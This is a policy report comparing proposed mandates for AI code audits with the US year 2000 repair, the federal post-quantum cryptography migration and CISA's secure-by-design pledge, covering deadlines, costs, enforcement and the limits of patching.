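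The organisations in the Qualys data closed more cases than in any earlier year, and their median time from detecting a case to closing it held steady at nine days. (Verizon's 43 days is longer probably because it runs until an organisation has repaired every affected machine.) But the number of cases Qualys counted grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in the four years to 2025, though some of that growth may reflect a longer catalogue and more machines in the data. Qualys, which sells automated repair, concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. Even so, its figures make it hard to believe that people could close it simply by working faster.

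All these figures predate the vulnerabilities that AI tools found in 2026, which are adding to the number that need patching. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft expects its releases to keep growing for some time.

Finding flaws still matters, however. The Verizon figures cover flaws that were already known, so they cannot show how many intruders used unknown ones. It is also unclear how dangerous the flaws found by AI are. VulnCheck knows of only two cases of exploitation among the 442 CVE records it credits to Anthropic, which could mean that the flaws were minor or that the patches arrived in time. For compiled industrial software, finding flaws may still be the harder part.

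### Why a plant cannot simply install the patch

Unlike an office computer, which can restart overnight, a controller in a power station or waterworks may run without a break for months or years, and its operator may have to stop part of the plant to update it. Many plants save updates for a planned shutdown. A bad patch can do more harm than the flaw it fixes, since a frozen controller may leave a pump running or a safety valve shut. Operators therefore wait for the equipment's maker to approve a patch, even one for a common component such as Windows, and then test it on spare equipment if they have any. Some devices are at remote sites that a technician has to visit.

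Control equipment also commonly lasts 15 or 20 years, longer than many makers support its software. After support ends, the maker won't patch flaws that an audit finds. The operator can still put the device behind a firewall, switch off a function it doesn't need, or watch its traffic more closely. US law already lets power companies decide against installing a security patch if they write a dated plan to reduce the danger in other ways.

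An audit can be useful even without a patch if the operator learns enough to act, including which device is affected and what access an attacker would need. A town with one water engineer can do little with a report that lists 300 findings, most of them rated high severity.

### A duty to scan without the means to fix

If a law required only an annual AI audit, a vendor with Mozilla's staff would probably benefit a great deal. But a vendor with three programmers could comply by running the same scan and filing the results without fixing the flaws. Its customers would be no safer, and it would hold a list of unrepaired flaws that a thief could steal.

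The duty could also shift work onto people it does not bind. If every bank and utility had to scan the open-source components it uses, thousands of organisations would run similar models over curl, find many of the same faults and send them to the same few maintainers, who have no legal duty to fix anything. Stenberg already receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools. A mandate that measured compliance by the number of scans or reports would encourage this duplication.

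The results so far support requiring vendors to audit their code and repair confirmed flaws, provided they hold the source code and have enough people to assess the findings. The case is much weaker for a small operator running compiled software on old equipment. Such an operator would probably prevent more break-ins by spending its limited staff time on flaws in its systems that attackers are known to exploit.

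## What did the year 2000 repair show about a fix with a fixed deadline?

In the late 1990s, governments pressed the operators of critical systems to find and repair one fault in old software before January 1, 2000. The American effort is well documented, and in 2026 people began comparing it to the rush to patch flaws found by AI. Regulators in the 1990s had three advantages. They knew what the fault was, they could test whether a system still had it, and nobody could postpone the deadline.

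### Two digits for the year

From the 1950s, programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so that 97 meant 1997. In 1999, a pension program could subtract 35 from 99 to find that someone born in 1935 was 64, but in 2000 it would subtract 35 from 0. The program might then stop, reject the pensioner, or carry on and pay the wrong amount. Programs that used future dates, such as those that scheduled loan repayments, had this problem years earlier. Some programs also failed to recognise 29 February 2000, because years ending in 00 are usually not leap years.

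Programmers could widen the year to four digits, which also meant converting the stored records. Or they could use "windowing", which kept two digits but read, say, 00 to 49 as the 2000s and 50 to 99 as the 1900s. Windowing was quicker, but two systems with different dividing years could misread each other's data.

Correcting a year 2000 error was usually cheap. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department report, attributed most of the cost to searching for errors and testing the repairs. The railway company Union Pacific had 7,000 programs with 12 million lines of code, and estimated that converting them would take 200,000 hours, or 100 people working for a year. Some experts found that 5–10% of software was still defective after repair and extensive checks. An AI model could probably do much of the searching today, but somebody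 would still have to test the repairs.

Chips built into machinery were a separate worry. An unknown number of them measured elapsed time by subtracting one clock reading from another, so if a pump ran through midnight at the start of 2000, its chip might record a flow lasting a century or a negative length of time.

### Five phases, starting late

Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), gave federal agencies a standard plan. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) divides the work into five phases:

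1. **Awareness:** persuade top managers that the problem is theirs, and appoint someone to run the programme.
2. **Assessment:** list every system, rank each by the harm its failure would do, and identify any that programmers cannot repair, for example because the source code is missing.
3. **Renovation:** convert, replace or retire systems, and build filters for data arriving from partners who have not converted theirs.
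4. **Validation:** test the repaired systems, preferably on separate machines that can simulate dates after 1999.
5. **Implementation:** put the repaired systems into service, if necessary running the old ones alongside them for a while.

GAO expected validation to take more than a year and perhaps over half the budget, because a repair could introduce new errors and each system exchanged data with many others. Agencies couldn't inspect most commercial software because suppliers didn't release the source code. GAO told agencies to test what they could and read the warranties carefully. A hospital that depends on its vendor to audit code with AI would be in much the same position.

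The schedule was already tight when GAO published the guide. Agencies needed to finish renovation by mid-1998, but by the end of August 1997 only 12 of the 24 major departments and agencies had finished assessment. The other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost. One cause was that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems before the repair began, according to the White House official in charge, cited in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). In January 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration still had no complete list of its critical systems, no overall strategy and no milestone dates. It recovered after setting up a strong central office.

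The 1997 guide said agencies "may consider" independent verification, but by 2000 GAO counted it among the reasons for the repair's success. Defence Department auditors had issued more than 200 reports on progress, and outside reviewers had found problems at the contractors that processed Medicare claims. The Energy Department considered independent checks of source code so useful that it recommended them for finding all kinds of errors, not only date faults.

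Agencies also had to write contingency plans in case systems failed despite the repairs, and some needed them. Shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 1 January 2000, the Pentagon lost the ability to process information from one of its satellite intelligence systems. It switched to backup procedures that covered its most urgent needs and restored the ground station by 3 January. Such plans also help with unknown flaws, because a hospital can practise working without its records system whatever the cause of an outage.

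### Who could compel the repair

No general American law required private companies to fix the date problem in their computer systems. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem said there was too little time for new federal regulation of industries that didn't already have strong regulators. It gave finance as an example of an industry with a strong regulator and small chemical producers as an example of one without.

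Inside government, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which controls agencies' budget requests, required quarterly progress reports from May 1997. A House subcommittee published report cards on agencies' progress, which the Energy Department said caught the attention of its senior managers. The share of critical systems that OMB reported as compliant rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. In October 1998 Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency money. The Treasury Department later said it could not have repaired some critical systems without that money and the freedom to move its own funds.

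The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, went further with private firms. It began asking about the date fault in its inspections in 1996. In 1998 it told public companies to disclose their position if they had not finished assessing the problem, or if the consequences would be material without repairs. It also required brokers above a minimum size to file reports on their preparations. In October 1998 the SEC (1998) charged 37 brokerages with failing to report, and the industry's self-regulatory body took action against 59 more for filing late, in both cases regardless of whether the firms' computers were ready.

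When the SEC first proposed the brokers' reports, it also wanted outside accountants to attest that firms had a reasonable basis for what they said in them. The accountants' professional body objected that no established criteria existed for judging a repair programme. The SEC's *Reports To Be Made by Certain Brokers and Dealers* describes the fixed list of procedures the two sides settled on. An accountant would check the firm's plan, repairs, tests and monitoring, and report any exceptions, but the standard report expressly gave no assurance that the firm was ready or would be. The SEC estimated the cost at about $27,000 per firm, or $66 million for 2,450 firms, although the accounting firms it contacted would not formally submit figures.

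The last and strongest rule was the SEC's *Year 2000 Operational Capability Requirements for Registered Broker-Dealers and Transfer Agents* (1999). It required firms to make their critical systems compliant by 31 August 1999, or certify that they would fix any material problem by 15 November. The SEC presumed that a broker had a material problem if it lacked written procedures, had not tested its repairs, or had left exceptions in its accountant's report unresolved, so the SEC didn't have to find the faulty code itself. A broker that certified it would make repairs but missed the November deadline had to stop its securities business by 1 December. Twenty-three brokers and one transfer agent, a firm that keeps shareholder records, told the SEC that they weren't ready in August. All 24 later certified that they were ready.

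A few commenters on the proposed rule, including the securities industry's trade association, objected that a broker could be presumed to have a problem because of a system another company controlled. The SEC agreed that a firm could not reasonably certify a system it did not control, and limited the presumption accordingly. Firms still had to ask their suppliers about readiness and make other arrangements if they found the answers unsatisfactory.

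Bank regulators had more power over suppliers, because they could examine companies that processed data for banks. In March 1998 Congress gave the supervisors of savings institutions and credit unions similar powers. Federal regulators jointly told banks to finish most internal testing of critical systems by the end of 1998, and to finish testing and have most repaired systems in service by 30 June 1999. Examiners graded each bank's progress, and regulators issued formal orders against some banks that fell behind.

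The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a letter in May 1998 to require nuclear plant operators to state within 90 days whether they had a suitable repair programme, and by 1 July 1999 whether their plants were ready. The wider power industry, which had no mandatory reliability standards until 2007, reported to the Energy Department through its own reliability council.

### Two laws about lawyers

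Companies had good reasons to keep quiet about what they found. A manufacturer that said its device would work could be sued if it didn't, and competitors worried that sharing information could violate antitrust law. These fears had widely obstructed information sharing, according to GAO's account of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the national effort.

The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 protected companies that shared information in good faith. Someone suing over an inaccurate statement generally had to prove that its maker knew it was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless about the truth. Companies could label a statement as a readiness disclosure, which generally kept it from being used in court to prove that what it said was true. The Act also relaxed antitrust law for cooperation on the date fault and let the government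 collect voluntary answers without having to release them to the public. Large telephone companies then offered information to smaller ones, and power companies held regional conferences on faulty chips and test methods.

The Y2K Act of July 1999 set rules for lawsuits over year 2000 failures. A customer had to give written notice before suing. The supplier then had 30 days to reply and, if it proposed a remedy, another 60 days to carry it out. The Act also limited punitive damages against small businesses and generally held each defendant responsible only for its own share of the harm. It did not cover personal injury claims. Congress wanted suppliers to spend the last months before 2000 repairing systems instead of preparing for court.

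Neither the 1998 law nor the Y2K Act required anyone to repair the year 2000 fault. A company could have ignored it and still used some of the Y2K Act's protections. The 1998 law is a precedent for the protection that companies now want before they share information about flaws with Gold Eagle.

### What the repair cost

Brown and Campbell estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per resident. In the peak years, 1998 and 1999, spending ran at about $30 billion a year, roughly 0.3% of national output. The estimate dates from November 1999, so its last two years were a forecast. The Senate committee collected several others:

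| Source of estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

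The federal figure is the most reliable because agencies reported their spending to OMB throughout the programme, although the committee elsewhere rounded it up to $8.5 billion. The world totals are much less reliable because organisations had no common method of counting, and many assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. Gartner and International Data Corporation also sold research and advice to the technology industry, which gave them some incentive to publish large estimates.

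Even a careful total of the spending would be hard to interpret, because many organisations replaced old systems that they would have had to replace a few years later anyway. The Commerce Department thought some of the spending had only brought forward useful investment. But programmers who spent 1998 looking for dates in code could not build anything else, and few programmers were idle.

### Was the spending necessary?

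People reported hundreds of computer problems after 1 January 2000, but none caused serious disruption, and sceptics soon asked what the money spent on repairs had achieved.

The Australian economist John Quiggin wrote in a 2005 article that countries and organisations that had done little to prepare came through about as well as those that had spent heavily. He argued that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. Officials had little reason to do this, because they would be blamed for a failure but not for an unnecessary repair.

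American records give this argument some support. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 indicated a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Ford had already concluded that the chips in its cars posed no problem. Brown and Campbell judged schools, health care and small businesses to be the least prepared parts of the American economy, and none of them suffered a serious breakdown either. Comparing them with the banks that had spent billions is more informative than comparing countries, because both groups operated in the same highly computerised economy.

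The comparison between countries has several weaknesses. Some countries that spent little also depended less on computers. Others started late and copied methods and tools that American firms had already paid to develop. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Software companies could also supply their corrections to customers in countries with no repair programme. Many organisations abroad set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem offered most of these explanations after admitting that it was surprised by how few problems occurred abroad.

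The records of failures are also poor. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. A company that fixed a billing error on 2 January had no reason to announce it.

Defenders of the spending can point to faults that programmers found in testing and to systems that failed because nobody had repaired them. By mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not upgraded their systems. An error also shut down a system that warns of dangerous wind shifts near airports. The outage lasted about two hours at eight sites and could have been serious in bad weather. These cases prove that the fault was real, but they also suggest that many failures were easy to fix,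 as Quiggin said, since contractors could send the claims back for correction.

Repair after failure works only if somebody notices the failure and can undo it. In early 2000, a date error caused a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Staff did not discover the error for months.

The Senate committee judged the whole effort justified, but it had helped to lead the campaign. Its better argument is that the low failure rate of chips was still unknown in early 1999, and organisations learned it by paying for tests. Repairing the large old systems that handled taxes, benefits and payments was probably worth the money, while much of the checking of minor equipment probably was not. The evidence is consistent with this view but cannot fully settle the question, because no heavily computerised country went without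 repairs.

### Does "Y2K 2.0" fit?

In April 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the technology writer Anil Dash compared the current security effort with the year 2000 repair in *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026). As in the 1990s, he wrote, organisations everywhere would have to update their systems at once. He also noted two differences, both important for a mandate. This time nobody knows which systems have the fault or on what date the trouble will start.

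A regulator could describe the year 2000 fault in a sentence. Under the SEC's definition, a broker had a material problem if a critical system misread any date in 1999 or 2000 and the error would impair a critical system if left uncorrected. Lawyers, programmers and examiners could all work from that definition. An AI audit, by contrast, looks for anything an attacker could use. A law could forbid exploitable flaws in general, but neither the company nor the inspector would have a list of them.

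Testing was also simpler in the 1990s. Staff could set a copy of the system to 31 December 1999, let it run past midnight and compare the results with the right answers. Even then, accountants refused to vouch for whole repair programmes, and some repaired software still had errors. A company can test in the same way whether it has fixed one flaw found by AI, but not whether other flaws remain. The early Mythos scan of curl probably missed many. A vendor that passes an audit in March may fail one in June with the same code because a better model has come out.

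The fixed deadline is the hardest feature of the year 2000 repair to reproduce. Lobbying could not delay it, and agencies worked harder as it approached. Governments can change the deadlines they set themselves. The SEC first proposed 15 October 1999 for the last repairs, then allowed another month, which was possible only because the year 2000 was still six weeks beyond that. FedRAMP moved its date for cloud suppliers forward by almost six months in 2026, and a later administration could move such a date back just as easily. A shared date also let organisations concentrate their staff. Japan planned to have 100,000 technicians on call on New Year's Eve, but nobody can keep that many on call for an attack that might come on any night.

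Dash's comparison also leaves out the attacker. Nobody was trying to set off the date fault, so an organisation could safely repair its payment system first and leave a minor booking program until January. An intruder may enter through the booking program because nobody is watching it, then move on to the payment system. The sceptics' preferred policy of waiting for failures is also riskier with security flaws, because a company can correct a wrong bill but cannot take back stolen patient records.

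The comparison with the year 2000 repair works best for flaws that are already public. A flaw in CISA's catalogue has an identifier, an agency can check whether it has installed the patch, and the June directive sets a deadline. Of these three, only the deadline is weaker than in 1999, because CISA wrote it and could extend it. A legislature can set a date by which companies must search for undiscovered flaws, but not a date by which their software must be free of them.

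## What does the post-quantum migration show about compelling a technical change?

Since 2022 the US government has been trying to make its agencies replace the public-key cryptography in their computer systems. The year 2000 repair had a fixed deadline, but the government has had to choose the deadlines for this change itself. As with undiscovered software flaws, nobody knows when attackers will be able to exploit the weakness. But agencies do know what to install, because the government has published a short list of approved replacements.

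### A threat from a computer nobody has built

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open network. Each has a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. To work out the private key from the public one, an attacker must solve a problem that takes ordinary computers far too long, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large quantum computer solve such problems (LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp, *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*, 2025). Someone with such a computer could read traffic protected this way and forge digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message or a software update. They could then send a power company malicious code that appears to be an update from its supplier.

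No machine of this kind is known to exist yet. Some experts expect one within 10 to 20 years, according to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026). Companies such as Microsoft have warned that one could arrive within five years, Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*.

Spies can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until they can decrypt it. OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) lists several obstacles to this. Systems change their keys often, so breaking one key reveals little. Almost everything on the internet is encrypted, even trivial data such as sports scores, so spies have to guess what is worth keeping, and storage costs money. OMB thought these obstacles would only slow down a capable adversary. Medical records and the names of intelligence sources stay sensitive for decades, and better encryption in 2030 will not protect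 records copied in 2026.

### From a memorandum to a deadline

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal technical standards, asked cryptographers for candidate algorithms in December 2016. It received 82, accepted 69 for study, and narrowed them down over three rounds. In August 2024 it published three standards: ML-KEM for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. It therefore took nearly eight years to produce a standard that a government could order anyone to use. A government that wanted a similar standard for AI auditing tools would have to work much faster, because the models change within months.

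The first orders came before the standards. In May 2022, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10) gave agencies a year to list their vulnerable systems and set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. That December, Congress passed the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which required OMB to guide the agencies and report to Congress on the cost.

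National security systems follow a separate timetable. In September 2022 the NSA published a list of approved algorithms for them, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. In the 2024 version of its timetable, the NSA wanted, by the end of 2030, to phase out equipment that could not support the algorithms. It required the algorithms to be used by the end of 2031, with some exceptions.

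President Trump then brought forward the civilian dates in Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). The order covers priority systems, which are those the government has designated as high-value assets and those whose failure or exposure would do the most serious harm. Two days later, OMB's director issued memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026).

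| Date | Who must act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2026 | Civilian agencies | Send a migration plan to OMB |
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers for national security systems | Buy quantum-resistant products |
| 31 December 2030 | Civilian agencies | Use the new key establishment on priority systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Covered contractors, under a rule still to be made | Comply with NIST's standards |
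| 31 December 2031 | Civilian agencies | Use the new signatures on priority systems |
| 2035 | Civilian agencies | Finish the remaining systems |

The order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030 for the more important federal systems, but less important ones still have until 2035. For those, OMB lets agencies consider risk and which products vendors sell. Otto overstates the change by reporting that the whole federal deadline moved to 2030.

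Key establishment comes first because an eavesdropper can record a key exchange now and break it once a capable quantum computer exists, while nobody can forge a signature until then. The extra year for signatures also fits what vendors can supply. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found that vendors were already shipping products with the new key exchange but lagged on signatures (Ivezic 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*).

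OMB asked agencies to include in their October plans an order of priority for systems, milestones, a way of working with suppliers, and an estimate of the money and staff required. It described five phases of work, but an appendix asks for milestones for "all three migration phases", so agencies may have submitted quite different plans. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of how many agencies delivered a plan, and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the plans. Outsiders have much less information than they did during the year 2000 repair, when a House subcommittee publicly graded agencies.

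### The chain that carries the duty

Replacing vulnerable cryptography under the President's order takes four steps. An agency finds where it uses that cryptography. NIST supplies a replacement standard. A vendor builds the standard into a product and has a laboratory test the product. The agency's purchasing rules then require that product.

Agencies have struggled with the first step, which is finding the cryptography they use. It is built into web servers, staff access cards, network equipment and purchased software, often without documentation. Automated tools can't scan every part of a network, so OMB also requires an annual manual inventory, in which staff research each piece of hardware and software. GAO checked 24 large agencies on three preparations: keeping an inventory, estimating the cost of the change, and testing the new algorithms. Only one agency had fully done any of these,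 and none had fully done all three. Most inventories left out some high-impact or high-value systems, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). One department said it had more than four million devices on its unclassified networks.

GAO finished its audit in September 2025, before the new order. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity, told the auditors that it had always expected the inventories to become more detailed each year, but NSM-10 had asked for them by May 2023. Three years after the President issued NSM-10, GAO attributed the gaps partly to a lack of cryptography experts and partly to missing processes and plans. A requirement to audit code with AI would depend on a similarly scarce group, the engineers who can judge whether a reported flaw is real.

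Some of this work could move to vendors. The order gives CISA until March 2027 to publish the minimum contents of a cryptographic bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the cryptography in a product. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, points out that similar lists of software components have been hard to standardise and keep up to date.

Purchasing rules extend the duty to migrate beyond government. CISA published a list of product categories in January 2026, and agencies should now require post-quantum cryptography when they buy in those categories. Contractors come under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. The order gives the council that writes it until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule making "covered contractors" comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. The rule would bind contractors only after the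 council takes comments and issues a final version, and its effect will depend largely on which contractors the council decides to cover. A second proposal, due in March 2027, would require contractors to have a process for receiving reports of vulnerabilities, including missing or unapproved encryption.

The order sets no deadline for operators of critical infrastructure. It only directs federal agencies to "assist" them in developing migration plans, so a private hospital or a city water utility can decline the help. Post-quantum cryptography will reach them mostly through products, because they buy many of the same browsers, operating systems and cloud services as the government.

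That route may work quite well for ordinary office technology. Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft plan to finish their migrations by 2029, a year before the first federal deadline for priority systems, and Apple, Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Meta have begun putting the new algorithms into products. It is hard to tell how much of this the mandate caused. These companies have their own secrets to protect, and needed a common standard so their products would work with everyone else's. NIST's standards may have influenced them more than the President's deadlines. Federal purchasing will have less influence on the makers of water-treatment controllers, for whom the government is a minor customer.

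### Seven billion dollars, roughly

In July 2024 OMB reported that migrating priority systems between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars. The Office of the National Cyber Director produced the estimate from agencies' own figures. OMB described the figures as "a rough order of magnitude rather than precise calculations" and told agencies to update them every year. A significant part of the total would pay to replace systems that cannot support new algorithms, because the manufacturer fixed the old ones in hardware or the machines lack the capacity.

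The total leaves out state and local governments, the private sector, and national security systems, for which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were preparing separate estimates. LaMacchia and colleagues expect the full cost to be significantly higher. The total is also doubtful because agencies based it on inventories that GAO later found incomplete and assumed a 2035 finish, which the President has since moved to 2030 and 2031 for the priority systems. Year 2000 repairs cost federal agencies more than $7.1 billion before adjusting for inflation, although that figure included the Pentagon.

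Funding is also uncertain. Like other executive orders, this one depends on Congress appropriating funds, and GAO found that agencies lacked processes for identifying how much money they needed. Congress voted its emergency money for the year 2000 repair only about 15 months before the deadline. Acting that late would probably not work here, because replacing equipment takes years. In October 2026, NIST wrote in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) that the deadlines "leave little margin", according to Coker.

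Leadership was another gap. GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) found that no single federal organisation was responsible for coordinating the national strategy, and that the strategy's documents had no performance measures and few milestones. GAO recommended that the National Cyber Director take charge. The director's office neither agreed nor disagreed, and in August 2025 it was still waiting for its new head to decide. The June 2026 order partly addresses the criticism by putting OMB's director and the National Cyber Director jointly in charge. Joint leadership is an improvement on having no leader, and OMB already has leverage over agencies through their budgets.

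### The queue for approved modules

A good encryption algorithm can fail if a programmer implements it badly, so federal agencies must generally use cryptographic modules that have passed an outside test. A module is the part of a product that does the encrypting. An accredited laboratory tests it under the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with Canada's cyber agency. NIST then reviews the results and issues a certificate. Canada, Japan and several industry regulators also use the certificates.

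In July 2024 OMB reported that several cryptographic changes close together had left more modules waiting than the programme could handle. It expected the post-quantum migration to need far more capacity. Vendors at that time commonly waited more than a year. NIST was hiring staff, expanding the laboratories' capabilities and looking for contractors to help with surges. The June 2026 order gives NIST until 19 December to revise and speed up the process.

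The certification queue also delays updates to existing products. A certificate covers one version of a module, so if the vendor changes the code, the new version may need another review. Until that finishes, a customer has to choose between the certified old version and the improved uncertified one. NIST has offered a shorter review for security fixes, but the customer still has to wait for it. A rule meant to guarantee sound cryptography can therefore keep an agency on code with a known flaw. It could also slow the move to post-quantum algorithms, since a vendor may have a finished product months before agencies can count it towards the 2030 deadline.

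AI auditing would make this worse. If a model finds ten flaws in a module over a year, each one is a reason for the vendor to change certified code. A regulator that certified the AI tools themselves would have a similar problem, because the certificate would apply to a model that its maker had probably already replaced.

### One family of mathematics

NIST's two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their designers used module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure, to make the algorithms fast. An advance in exploiting that structure could threaten both key establishment and signatures.

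Cryptographic schemes have failed suddenly before. SIKE, a well-regarded candidate based on different mathematics, reached the fourth round of NIST's competition in July 2022, and within weeks researchers broke it with only an ordinary computer. NIST has also had to withdraw a finished standard, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, over suspicions that it had been deliberately weakened.

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results on lattices that it had found with unreleased Claude models. The main result is a new quantum algorithm for some module-lattice problems. It would need far less work than earlier attacks on very large keys, but vastly more at the key sizes people use, where even the earlier attacks were out of reach. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel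 of 21 cryptographers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic" in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the standards are not broken.

The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether the improvements will matter at practical sizes. The panel recommends continuing the migration, since a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also urges organisations to choose the highest security level their applications can support.

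Two days later the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but asked industry to hurry, and it was unclear whether they meant Anthropic's work (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA's accompanying guidance kept the lattice standards. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. An operator deciding how much to spend on a faster migration therefore has to trust a warning that doesn't name the algorithm at risk.

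The main post-quantum algorithms have few backups. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a second method of key establishment, and expected to have a draft standard in about a year. In October 2026 NIST still listed HQC as under development and had no plans for another, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). Signatures already have an alternative in SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions, a much older and better-understood tool. But its signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA, and the larger size is a burden for small devices and slow links. The NSA doesn't approve SLH-DSA for national security systems, though it allows other hash-based methods for signing software and firmware.

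### Doubling up, and being able to change

A hybrid scheme uses an old algorithm and a new one together. In a hybrid key exchange, the two computers run both methods and mix the two resulting secrets into one key, so an attacker has to break both. For signatures, the sender signs twice and the recipient checks both. Hybrids use more computing power and are harder to build correctly. OMB allows them, but Vought calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

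The usual pairing of ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method protects well if an ordinary computer breaks the new algorithm, as happened with SIKE, or if the new code contains a mistake. It does little against an attack like Anthropic's, because anyone with a quantum computer large enough to attack the lattice half could already break the elliptic-curve half. Combining two post-quantum algorithms built on different mathematics would protect against that, and CIRG encourages this sort of hybrid. For key establishment, the natural partner for ML-KEM is HQC, but its standard is unfinished, so agencies can't yet buy a product that meets it.

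The other hedge is cryptographic agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. OMB's guidance suggests keeping the choice of algorithm in a settings file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new software release, and using protocols that let two computers agree on an algorithm they both support. An attacker who can interfere with this negotiation may get both computers to use the weakest algorithm they share, so administrators must also be able to remove old algorithms entirely. The systems that store and issue keys must also handle the new types of key.

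Cryptographic algorithms are easiest to change in a web service, which its owner can update in an afternoon. They are hardest to change in equipment that has its cryptography fixed in a chip or too little memory for larger keys and signatures. The NSA warned in December that buyers who ignore this now may later have to replace hardware at high cost. A plant controller bought in 2027 may still be running in 2045, and the purchase contract may be the operator's only real chance to require that its algorithms be replaceable.

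## What did CISA's secure-by-design pledge achieve without compulsion?

The US government could order its own agencies to repair date faults and replace old cryptography, but CISA tried persuasion to improve the security of commercial software in general. In May 2024 it invited software companies to sign a public pledge to make their products safer, and hundreds did. Some reported real improvements, but nobody seems to have measured how much the pledge contributed to them.

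### Moving the burden to the vendor

When a vendor ships every copy of a product with the same password, thousands of customers have to change it themselves, and some never will. The vendor could prevent this by giving each copy its own password. President Biden's March 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for moving this kind of responsibility from users to the organisations best able to reduce the risk. CISA began its secure-by-design campaign the next month.

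In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, compared the state of software to car safety before seat belts. People used to blame drivers for deaths that better cars could have prevented, and Easterly thought they now similarly blamed users for not installing updates. In 2007 MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" software defects, meaning well-known mistakes that are easy to exploit. Ten of them were still on its 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

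Easterly credited public demand with making cars safer, but compulsion also played a large part. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, and federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968.

CISA had wanted firmer commitments than the final pledge contained. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry executives pushed back because they feared CISA was trying to regulate software security without the authority to do so. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, was happy that the agency had listened to companies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

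### Seven goals and no enforcement

The pledge covers software sold to organisations, including cloud services. It leaves out physical products, although companies may report on those too. Signatories promise a good-faith effort towards seven goals over the following year, which CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* sets out with examples of acceptable evidence:

| Goal | What signatories work towards | Example of evidence |
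|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | More customers using a second proof of identity besides a password | Share of users who have it, over time |
| Default passwords | Fewer products that ship with one shared password | Number of products that still do |
| Classes of flaw | Far fewer flaws of at least one type | Causes of the company's published flaws |
| Patches | More customers installing them | Share of customers on each version |
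| Disclosure policy | Permission for outsiders to test products, with a promise not to sue them for good-faith work | The published policy |
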